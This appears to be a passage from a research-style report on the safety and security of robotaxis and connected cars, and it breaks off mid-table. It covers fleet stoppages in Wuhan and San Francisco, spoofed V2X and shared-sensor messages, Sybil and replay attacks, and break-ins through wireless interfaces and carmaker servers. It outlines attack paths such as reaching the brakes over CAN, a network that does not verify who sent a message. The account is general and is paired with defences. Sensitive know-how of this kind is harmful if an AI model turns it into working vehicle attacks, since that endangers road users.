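The stoppage also overwhelmed or disrupted the backup channels. One passenger's emergency calls were repeatedly cut off, and the passenger needed more than 20 attempts to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another passenger reached an operator within seconds, opened the door and left.

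San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months before restoring them in July. Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan around the beginning of August. A draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires a car's onboard system to handle unstable communication or a failure of remote assistance.

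### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the cause was unclear at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, listed three possible explanations, which he described as speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the cars could not reach remote staff, their software rejected the staff's advice, or the company managed the queue of requests badly.

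Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

According to Waymo's filing to California's regulator (Waymo, 2026), some lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual number. Some cars stayed at junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

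Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for an answer about a dark signal.

This timing suggests that the queue was the main cause of the long waits. A total network failure would probably have caused trouble as soon as the cars lost contact, not when the number of requests rose. But a Waymo spokesperson said at the time that the power cut's "impact on local connectivity" had also delayed some confirmations, according to a San Francisco Standard article reposted by LightSource. Waymo has not published how many requests the network delayed and how many were waiting for a free member of staff.

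The dark traffic signals started the problem, but the cars could usually get through those intersections. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars.

A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose 20 staff each handle a request in 30 seconds, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer to begin. Waiting cars also block others, which may then need help themselves.

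Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a March 2026 city hearing. Even with all of them on duty and none serving another city, each would have had about 12 cars in the affected area.

The stoppages delayed emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another fully blocked a street near a fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because refusing new rides did not move the cars that were already stuck.

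The city's figures probably leave out many incidents, since its staff were dealing with the emergency and not recording every stopped car. But SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo's records of when and where its cars stopped could resolve much of this uncertainty, but the company treats them as confidential.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This makes the cars less dependent on the network and the staff, but it removes a human check at some junctions. The change is probably worthwhile if the cars' own judgement was as good as the 7,000 crossings suggest.

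Smith argues that the stoppages also raise a question about the cars' automation level. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or parks somewhere suitable while it waits for advice fits Level 4. He considers Level 3 more appropriate for a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, because it still depends on a human to get it out of trouble.

### Overload without a broken link

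A fleet can also block a street even when all its messages arrive. In the 2025 prank, about 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once. The organiser said dozens of cars came, waited about ten minutes and left when nobody got in. Waymo then stopped accepting rides near the street until the next morning. Each order was valid by itself, so checking messages for forgery would not have helped. The company had to notice that too many cars were heading to one place.

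On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes a jam that lasted for hours. Neither account mentions a network fault. A remote assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery even over a good link, so the company needs people nearby who can reach it.

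San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each fleet and to have companies test them with the city. This seems reasonable given how these stoppages arose. A few remote staff may be enough for fifty cars that occasionally need help, but an earthquake could leave thousands of cars needing help at once and also cut the mobile network. Extra staff could not help cars that had lost their connection, so those cars would have to get out of the way by themselves.

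## False messages from trusted senders

A V2X message can arrive on time and undamaged but contain a false position or speed. Digital signatures let a car reject messages from unknown radios. They don't help when a trusted radio sends false data, either because someone has tampered with the radio or because the sending car's sensors are wrong.

### What a signature proves

In the US system, each radio stores a secret number, called a private key, and a certificate containing the matching public key. The radio uses the private key to sign every message. A receiver checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the message. A central authority signs the certificate, so the receiver can also tell an enrolled radio from a home-made one.

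If a car used one certificate for years, anyone with receivers along the road could follow it. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that instead gives each car many short-lived pseudonym certificates, which do not identify the car or its owner. The car switches between them, for example every five minutes. At full size, the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles, or roughly 20 per vehicle per week. Separate organisations run different parts of the system, so at least two would have to collude to track a car.

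Someone who receives all of a car's messages can still track it by linking the positions they contain. The industry paper *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (5GAA, 2020) identifies privacy risks that remain unresolved.

A valid signature proves that an enrolled radio sent exactly this message, but not that the position in it is correct. An owner could tamper with the radio or with the sensor data it receives. Even if the owner does nothing wrong, someone else could spoof the car's GNSS receiver, and the car would then sign and broadcast the false position, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out.

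Brecht and colleagues list false messages with valid signatures among the threats the system must counter. A risk assessment for the project concluded that such messages would not directly endanger lives, and that the main risk was drivers switching off the warning system after too many false warnings. But the assessment assumed that messages would only trigger warnings to a driver, which is not true of a self-driving car that brakes in response to a message.

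### Kinds of false message

VeReMi, a widely used collection of simulated V2X messages, includes several kinds of false data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five of them: a position that never changes, the true position plus a constant offset, random positions, random speeds, and correct data that the sender deliberately delays.

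Some false messages are much easier to detect than others. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and sending ten messages a second should move 2 metres between messages, so receivers can detect random positions immediately. A constant offset of 5 metres is harder to detect because the reported position still moves 2 metres each time. Delaying a message does more harm if the sender also replaces the measurement time with the current time, because receivers then treat an old position as current.

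One radio can also send messages that appear to come from several cars that do not exist, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Pseudonym certificates make this easier because each car holds many valid ones, and receivers cannot tell that they belong to the same car. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) describes attacks that simulate a traffic jam with a grid of invented cars, flood the network with messages, or imitate real cars by repeating their old messages. The invented cars all share one radio, which can help defenders find them.

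In a replay attack, the attacker records a real message and sends it again. The signature is still valid because nothing in the message has changed. Receivers can reject most replays by checking timestamps and sequence numbers, but they must do so before the message reaches the driving software. A copy sent quickly to another part of the city would still have a recent timestamp, but a receiver could detect it because the position in the message would be too far away for direct radio contact.

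### One car against a traffic signal

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a traffic-signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG uses messages from approaching cars to decide how long each light stays green. It had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled one car with a valid certificate, knew the junction's layout and signal settings, and could send false positions and speeds, perhaps while parked nearby.

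I-SIG plans its green lights using each car's expected arrival time. To save computing time, the default version gives each direction only one green period per plan, so it tries to keep the light green until the last expected car has passed. A false report of a late-arriving car therefore prolongs one green light while real cars wait on the other roads.

The researchers tested this on 873 simulated traffic situations. False data from one car increased total delay in 99.9% of them, by an average of 68.1%. Since I-SIG normally reduces delay by 26.6%, the result would be

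$$(1 - 0.266) \times 1.681 = 1.234,$$

or 23.4% more delay than without the system.

A longer plan gives each direction a second green period, so the software can leave a very late car until then. This reduced the average increase to 11.5%. But the developers told the researchers that even a slightly longer plan took over three seconds on the roadside computer, which was too risky because the whole calculation had to finish in about five to seven seconds.

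Both versions have another weakness while many cars lack radios. I-SIG has to estimate how many of these cars are waiting, and it assumes that a queue reaches back to the last stopped car that reports its position. One false report of a stopped car far from the junction can therefore make I-SIG estimate a full lane of cars that do not exist.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a real junction, using traffic they had counted from an hour of video. The attack continued for the whole hour:

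| Cars with radios | Extra delay, default plan | Extra delay, longer plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The longer plan did worse in mixed traffic because it could postpone the same real cars repeatedly. Queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. In one run, about 22% of the cars that arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

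The researchers propose three defences. Engineers could design a planning method that is harder to mislead when few cars have radios. They could also install faster roadside computers that can handle longer plans, though this alone would help mainly once nearly all cars have radios. Finally, the system could compare messages with sensors that the attacker does not control, such as cameras or the vehicle detectors already under many stop lines. Shen, Wan and colleagues later pursued this idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*.

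### Cars that share their sensor data

Cars can also use each other's sensors to see round corners, a method called collaborative perception. They can exchange raw lidar points, lists of detected objects, or feature maps, which are grids of numbers from an intermediate stage of the detection software. Most research uses feature maps because they need less bandwidth than raw points and preserve more detail than object lists.

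Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) simulated attacks by one malicious participant, with three to five connected cars in each case (*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*). The attacker tried to add a ghost vehicle in 300 cases and to remove a real one in another 300. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Data the cars share | Ghost added | Real vehicle removed |
|---|---|---|
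| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

With object lists, the attacker can create a ghost by adding an entry, but cannot delete a real vehicle from an honest car's list. The study counted a ghost as a success if the detected object overlapped the intended place at all, so some ghosts may have been slightly out of position.

The researchers also recorded eight scenarios with three cars on the University of Michigan's test track and replayed the data with attacks added. In one replay, Baidu's Apollo software stopped for a ghost vehicle during a right turn. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle until it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision, though no real cars crashed.

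As a defence, each car shares a map that marks areas of the road as occupied, free or unknown. The software raises an alarm if it detects an object where an honest car sees free space, or detects nothing where an honest car sees an object. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5% with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the detection rates for individual attacks were only 81% to 84%. In the replays, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. With that much warning, a car travelling at 50 km/h can just stop before a stationary obstacle if it starts braking within half a second and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared.

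The shared maps also show an attacker which areas the honest cars cannot see. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this information to choose where and when to add a ghost. In simulation, the defence's success rate fell from 83.5% to 32.0% against ghosts. It fell less against removals, from 90.1% to 78.2%, probably because an attacker removing a visible vehicle has fewer locations to choose from.

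Another attack makes a real vehicle appear to move into the victim's lane. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, limited the false shift to half a metre in each frame. The shifts added up to an error of about 1.4 metres in the vehicle's tracked position, which caused an error of 3 to 5 metres in its predicted path. Existing defences detected at most about 13% of these attacks because the false position still overlapped the real vehicle.

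The predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of cases based on simulated data and 7% to 11% of those based on recordings from real vehicles. The researchers also tested how a simulated car responded to the attack in 22 cases. It braked unnecessarily in nine of 12, and hiding a vehicle's approach increased the risk of a collision in four of the other ten.

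Their own defence examines only the objects that could affect the car's driving, so a small change is not lost in a large feature map. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated data and about half in real recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the software checked one object ten times a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Checking only objects on which the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree should reduce the number of false alarms.

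### Checking whether a message is true

Misbehaviour detection means finding false messages and the radios that send them. The simplest method is to check whether the data are physically possible. A car cannot jump 50 metres in a tenth of a second or occupy the same space as another car. These checks work well against random values but miss a constant offset or a slow drift.

A car can also check a message against its own sensor data. If a message places another car 20 metres ahead on an empty road, the lidar should show that nothing is there. This check fails when a building hides that part of the road, which is also when the message would be most useful. A car could be designed to slow down for a reported vehicle that its sensors can't detect, but not to enter a junction solely because a message indicated that the road was clear. False messages could then still delay the car but would be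 less likely to cause a collision.

Nearby cars may see things that the car cannot. If most of them are honest, software can reject data that disagree with the majority, but a Sybil attacker can create a false majority by using several identities. With three honest cars and one attacker who uses four identities, the attacker wins the vote four to three. An attacker could also send false data only to the victim, so that the other cars have nothing unusual to report.

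Software can detect invented cars by looking for identities that move together. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) reports a 99% detection rate in areas with few vehicles and roadside units. The paper notes that earlier methods often gave false alarms when real cars followed similar paths, as they do in a traffic jam. Comparing the physical characteristics of the radio signals can provide separate evidence that several identities share one transmitter.

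Some defences for shared sensor data look for a group of neighbours whose combined picture agrees with the car's own. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes one called ROBOSAC, which tests random groups. This approach works only if the car's own sensors are reliable. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that instead compares each new picture with the last one the software accepted. In the paper's tests, the similarity between successive pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 with one.

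Their software divides the cars into two groups in each frame and checks the picture from each group. If $k$ cars send false data, a random group contains none of them with probability of about $2^{-k}$. The software can therefore estimate $k$ from $\eta$, the share of checks that find no problem:

$$k \approx \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

If a quarter of the checks find no problem, there are probably two malicious cars. Cars that never belong to a group with a good picture become suspects.

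In simulations with five cars, the method identified every attacker, even when four of the five were malicious. With two attackers, one attack reduced a detection score from 81 to 17 out of 100, and the defence raised it to 69. The car scored 56 using only its own sensors, so ignoring all shared data would have been much better than trusting it without a defence.

The method assumes that the first picture is correct. With 20 cars, it could need up to 500 frames, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second. Many of the cars would have driven away by then. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that changed the picture suddenly, but shifts of half a metre might escape detection because each picture would still resemble the last.

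Finally, a central authority can exclude a radio from the system. Cars report suspicious messages, and the authority decides whether to add the sender to a revocation list. Other cars ignore a listed sender's messages, but only after the list reaches them, which may be long after the false message caused harm. In the US design, one entry covers all of a car's pseudonym certificates. Cars need room for at least 10,000 entries, enough for one vehicle in 30,000 if the system covered 300 million.

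The authority also has to distinguish an attacker from an honest car with a spoofed GNSS receiver, and recognise false reports against honest cars. Brecht and colleagues left the detection methods to later work. *Misbehaviour Detection in V2X Communications* also predicts difficulties for the US system as more cars join.

### Few real-world tests

In 2017, the US government proposed requiring V2V radios in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that, even with such a rule, it would take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have the radios. The industry is still working out how to manage certificates at scale, the subject of 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025).

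Researchers have therefore had few opportunities to test these attacks in ordinary traffic. I-SIG had controlled real junctions, but researchers attacked it only in simulation. The attacks on shared sensor data used simulated drives or recordings from a few vehicles.

Most of these studies also gave the attacker a copy of the detection software. This is realistic if all participating cars use the same software, but less so if each manufacturer uses its own and keeps it secret. Secrecy may not help much, though. An attack that Zhang, Zhang and Mao developed on one detection model succeeded in 87.5% of cases against a car using a different one. The two models exchanged data through a common format, which any system for sharing feature maps between manufacturers would need.

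The defences are also hard to judge without wide deployment. Tests with a few cars cannot measure how often uncompromised radios send wrong positions because of poor GNSS reception, worn sensors or faulty software. These errors could cause most of the alarms in a large fleet, and a system that revoked certificates too readily would exclude many uncompromised cars.

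## Break-ins through wireless interfaces

An intruder who breaks into the car's computers can control the car directly, whereas an attacker who spoofs a sensor relies on the software to react badly to false information. In the model of the car's motion, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, a spoofed sensor leads the software to compute a wrong command $u_k$ from a wrong estimate. An intruder can replace $u_k$ itself or change the software that computes it. The car may then accelerate towards a stopped lorry even though it has detected and tracked the lorry correctly.

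Comparing the sensors with each other doesn't reveal this, because their readings all agree. But a break-in normally depends on a mistake in software or in how a company runs its servers, and the company can correct the mistake once it knows about it.

### From an outside connection to the brakes

An attacker may be able to break into a modern car through its cellular unit, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, radio key or, if the car is electric, a charging cable that carries data as well as power. The maker's web service is another way in, because when an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app, the maker's server passes the command to the car over the mobile network. An attacker has to be within a few tens of metres to use Bluetooth, but can attack a web service from another continent.

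Getting from one of these connections to the brakes usually takes three steps:

1. The intruder takes over the computer behind the connection. This is often the telematics unit, which handles the cellular link, or the infotainment system, which runs the screen and the music.
2. The intruder gets past the gateway, a computer that decides which messages may pass from the outward-facing systems to the networks that carry driving commands.
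3. The intruder sends commands to the electronic control units, the small computers that operate the brakes, steering, engine and locks. A car can have as many as a hundred of them.

The first step alone may expose the car's location or the sound in the cabin. An intruder who uses the web service doesn't have to break into the car, but can send only the commands that the maker built into the server. For most private cars, these include locating, unlocking and starting the car, but not steering it.

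### Why a control unit cannot tell who sent a command

Most cars connect their control units with a controller area network (CAN), which dates from the 1980s. A classic CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, which shows what kind of data it carries, and up to eight bytes of data. Every unit on the wire receives every message and selects the ones it needs. Messages have no verified sender, so a brake unit can't distinguish a request to slow down sent by the driving computer from one sent by a hijacked infotainment system. Each message includes a checksum to detect accidental damage, but a forger can compute a correct one.

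The designers of the car's internal network assumed that only the manufacturer's own units would ever be connected to it, which was reasonable when cars had no radio links. They also made each unit disconnect itself after too many errors, so that a faulty one could not block the others. An intruder can abuse this rule to disconnect a working unit.

Engineers can add an authentication code to a message, which is a short number computed from the message, a counter and a secret key. The counter prevents an intruder from replaying an old message. If the code is 24 bits long, a random guess has a one in $2^{24}$ chance of being right, or about one in 17 million. A typical CAN network carries around 4,000 full messages a second, so an intruder who filled it with guesses would need 70 minutes on average to succeed once, and the flood would be easy to notice. But the code and counter can take up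 half of an eight-byte message. They also don't help if the intruder controls a unit that holds the key, much as a signature doesn't help against a V2X radio that its owner has tampered with.

CAN XL, the newest version, allows much longer messages and is meant for driver-assistance systems in future cars. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in the standard. An intruder who already controls one computer on the network could use them to replace messages, take other computers offline, or send different information to different systems. Researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware on a test bench. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on classic CAN. CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also kept every known weakness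 of the older versions.

An attacker must first get into a car some other way to exploit these flaws. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so the standard can still be changed before carmakers build it into millions of cars. The researchers proposed changes that would prevent several of the attacks, and also recommended message authentication and monitoring. One manufacturer has released a fix for its device.

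### From the first studies to the Jeep recall

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a computer to a car's internal network and showed that they could disable the brakes and stop the engine. In 2011, the same group got in without touching the car, over Bluetooth and the mobile network among other routes, and again reached the brakes. That result removed an obvious objection to the earlier work, that anyone able to connect a computer to the car could also cut its brake lines.

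The public paid far more attention in 2015, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a highway. They cut power to the wheels from miles away. At low speed they could also disable the brakes, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). A year later, Miller and Valasek turned the wheel at higher speeds, but with a laptop plugged into the car.

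### Break-ins reported in 2025 and 2026

Researchers found most of the recent weaknesses before any known criminal use. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service that he and Shubham Shah discovered in November 2024 and that became public in January 2025. Shah and Curry's *Hacking Two Automakers* (2026) reports a similar break-in at two unnamed companies. IT-Online covers the security company Kaspersky's investigation of another carmaker's systems. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied Bluetooth units that dealers add to cars. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) gives the testers' account of a demonstration on Australian television.

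| Target | Position or weakness needed | What the researchers reached |
|---|---|---|
| Subaru's web service | A few personal details or a number plate | Location, a year of location history, locks, engine start and stop |
| Two carmakers' login servers | Flaws in the servers | Location, vehicle data, locks, engine start and stop |
| A carmaker's telematics system | Flaws in servers, including a contractor's | Altered telematics software, then the engine and transmission |
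| Dealer-installed Bluetooth units | Bluetooth range | Door locks |
| BYD Shark 6 pickup | Access to the cabin to install software | Infotainment system; lights and wipers only through tapped wiring |

The web services gave access to a very large number of cars but few of their functions. Subaru's flaw affected every connected vehicle in the United States, Canada and Japan, but the listed commands are more useful for stalking or theft than for causing a crash. SecurityWeek describes a similar case in which a researcher used a carmaker's dealer website to track, unlock and start a friend's car.

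Kaspersky's result is more serious because access extended from the servers to the car's internal network. IT-Online mentions the engine and transmission and describes a potential danger to people in the car. Kaspersky blamed common failings such as weak passwords and publicly accessible web services. It is unclear whether the carmaker has corrected all of them.

Break-ins that give control of the steering are rarer. In April 2025, the security company PCAutomotive showed that it could break into a 2020 Nissan Leaf over Bluetooth and then turn the steering wheel remotely, even while the car was moving. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures. According to WardsAuto, another security company, PlaxidityX, claims to have gained control of safety-critical systems in an electric car over Wi-Fi just before production began. PlaxidityX sells protection against such attacks, so its claim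 deserves some caution.

In the BYD demonstration, Fortify Labs set out to show how someone could abuse a manufacturer's remote access, and did not try to break in from a distance. The testers needed physical access to install their software, but could then control it remotely. They tapped the car's wiring to imitate a hijacked control unit, which let them darken the lights and start the wipers. The separation between the infotainment system and more sensitive parts kept them from reaching the cameras.

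BYD's engineers reproduced the infotainment flaw but said an occupant had to approve any request for the microphone or location, according to Zurvas (2026) in *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims*, a blog post that calls the broadcast highly biased. This is weak protection against an abusive partner, who can approve the request on the touchscreen while installing the software. Fortify Labs withheld its method for that reason.

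Server flaws are the quickest to fix because the company controls the server. Subaru needed less than 24 hours, according to ThaiCERT's *A vulnerability in Subaru Starlink allows remote hacking of vehicles* (2025), and Shah and Curry report about two hours for their two carmakers. Flaws in the cars' own equipment take longer to fix, and BYD was still validating its update in October 2026.

Yu, Wei and colleagues estimate that more than two million vehicles have a vulnerable Bluetooth unit. The manufacturer released a patch on July 20, 2026, but owners have to download an app to install it. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* quotes a researcher who says many owners don't know their car is vulnerable. Some never asked for the unit, which the dealer had installed before they bought the car.

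Apps, websites and cloud services outside the car account for more than a third of connected-car software flaws, according to research covered in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026). In *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* (Göteborgs universitet), researchers at the University of Gothenburg warn that the weaknesses have moved there from the car's own computers. However, the number of known flaws also depends on where people look, and a researcher can test a website without buying a car.

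### What changes when a fleet has no drivers

The driver of the hijacked Jeep could still steer and brake for most of the demonstration. A robotaxi passenger may have no steering wheel or pedals, and a "pull over" button doesn't help if its request goes to software the intruder controls.

A robotaxi company's servers can also send more powerful commands than a private owner's app. The app can unlock the car, while the servers control where the company's cars go. If staff can drive the cars remotely, as Tesla's do with stuck Cybercabs, an attacker who took over that system might be able to steer a car without altering anything inside it. Waymo's remote staff give advice while the car keeps control. This should limit the damage, provided the car still rejects advice that would cause a collision.

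A break-in through a central server could affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose each of 4,000 robotaxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of a break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent. About four cars a year would be affected, probably on different days. If the only way in is through a central server, with the same one-in-1,000 chance, the average is still four cars a year. But an intruder would reach all 4,000 cars at once in about one year in 1,000, and none in the other years. Emergency services could cope much more easily with the scattered break-ins.

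Companies already operate at this scale. A single recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars that might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cause was a fault rather than an attack, but it shows how widely one weakness can spread when cars share software. Uber, Nuro and Lucid, which originally agreed on at least 20,000 cars over six years, began testing without safety drivers in November (Gil, 2026, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*).

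An intruder could do harm by stopping self-driving cars, without making them crash. Fleets have already blocked streets without any intrusion, and a criminal who could stop every car might demand money to release them. Fortify Labs considers ransomware an overlooked risk of the remote access that manufacturers build into their vehicles.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously taking over the driving of a driverless car on a public road. Companies may not publish every break-in, and until recently there were few such cars to attack. Criminals do exploit the internal networks of ordinary cars. Thieves have removed headlights to reach the wiring behind them and sent forged messages that unlocked and started the car. They wanted the car, which may partly explain why thefts are well documented and remote takeovers are not.

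### Defences inside the car and at the company

**Separated networks** put the infotainment and cellular units on different wires from the brakes and steering, with a gateway between them. The gateway should pass only the few messages the car needs. A driverless car needs more of these messages than an ordinary car, because route changes and advice from remote staff must reach the driving computer.

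Signed updates let the car check that new software came from its maker. The car should check the signature again at every start, in case someone has altered the software since the last check. Malicious software can still carry a valid signature if an intruder steals the signing key or slips code into an update before the company signs it, and every car will then accept that software.

Companies often send an update to a few cars before the rest of the fleet. If 1% of a 4,000-car fleet receives it first and a fault shows up in 5% of cars, the chance of seeing the fault at least once among those 40 cars is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. This works well for accidental faults, but an attacker could write code that does nothing until a set date, when the whole fleet has it. To guard against that, a company can keep the signing key on a separate, protected machine and require two people to approve each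 update.

**Intrusion detection** looks for unusual traffic on the internal network. Many CAN messages repeat at fixed intervals, so if a speed reading that should arrive 100 times a second arrives 200 times, someone may be adding forged ones. The false-alarm rate has to be very low, because even one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would produce 60 a day across 4,000 cars that each drive 15 hours a day. Timing checks can also miss an intruder who takes over the genuine sender and keeps its normal timing.

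**Limits in the control units** restrict what any command can do, whoever sent it. A steering unit can refuse a sharp turn at high speed, for instance. But a car at 30 metres per second that steers with a sideways acceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary cornering, moves a metre sideways in

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1}{3}} \approx 0.8 \text{ seconds}.$$

An intruder can make the car leave its lane with steering commands that stay within the limits. The limits can prevent a rollover, but they can't block a malicious lane change that uses the same commands as a normal one. A separate computer with its own sensors could check whether each command leads towards an obstacle and stop the car if necessary, as long as the intruder can't reach that computer too.

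### Rules for carmakers and limits on foreign parts

UN Regulation 155, adopted in June 2020, requires carmakers to show that they manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks to their servers. Authorities assess the carmaker's procedures and the vehicle before approving a new type for sale. The companion Regulation 156 covers software updates. The European Union has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024, and carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to help show that they comply.

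Approval under Regulation 155 doesn't mean that a car has no flaws. In discussing a proposed security rating for car buyers, Fortify Labs says that crash protection stays much the same after a car leaves the factory, but a car that is secure today may later turn out to be vulnerable. Regulation 155 partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep monitoring for attacks after the sale. The United States does not require this approval. NHTSA recommends several layers of protection and rapid detection of attacks, but its guidance is voluntary.

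US rules focus more on where the technology comes from. In January 2025, the Commerce Department adopted a rule against new cars with communication or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. It applies from the 2027 model year, and limits on communication hardware begin in 2030. The concern is that a foreign government could order a supplier to collect data or interfere with cars, which would not require a break-in.

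The proposed Connected Vehicle Security Act would go further by adding ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China, according to *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, warned in July that the bill would need substantial revision to become law, according to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026).

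Lidar remains largely exempt, as Begeek's *Le lidar chinois s’impose dans l’automobile américaine, mais à quel prix ?* (2026) explains, and low prices have attracted US carmakers to Chinese models. The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory is examining whether these sensors pose a security risk, according to a TechCrunch report that Internetua (2026) relayed in August. Two anonymous sources told TechCrunch that one or more companies in the electric and self-driving car industry were paying for the review, which the laboratory declined to discuss. Senator Tammy Baldwin, a co-sponsor of one of several bills on the subject, told TechCrunch that she was mainly worried about military and industrial espionage.

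Espionage is probably easier to control than sabotage. A car lidar normally has no mobile connection of its own, so it would have to send its data through the car's other computers, where a well-designed gateway could block it. A lidar sabotaged at the factory could leave a pedestrian out of its data without sending any forbidden messages, and the car would need a camera or radar to notice the omission. No public evidence shows that any Chinese lidar does this.

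## How a sensor error reaches the brakes and steering

A forged echo or a misread sign matters only if it changes how the car moves. To do that, the error must pass through sensor fusion, tracking, prediction and planning, and each stage can shrink, remove or worsen it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) followed errors through these stages in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers covering cars, ground robots and drones.

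Researchers drew a graph for each attack. It starts with the attacker's action, such as firing laser pulses at a lidar, follows the resulting errors through the software, and ends with a physical result such as hard braking. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to reach the next step. Fifteen specialists checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they can show where an attack might fail but not how often.

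### Precision, continuity and intensity

The review grades each error on three main attributes. A frame here is one camera image or lidar scan.

| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: how well the attacker controls the error | No control | Aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | Precise and reliable control |
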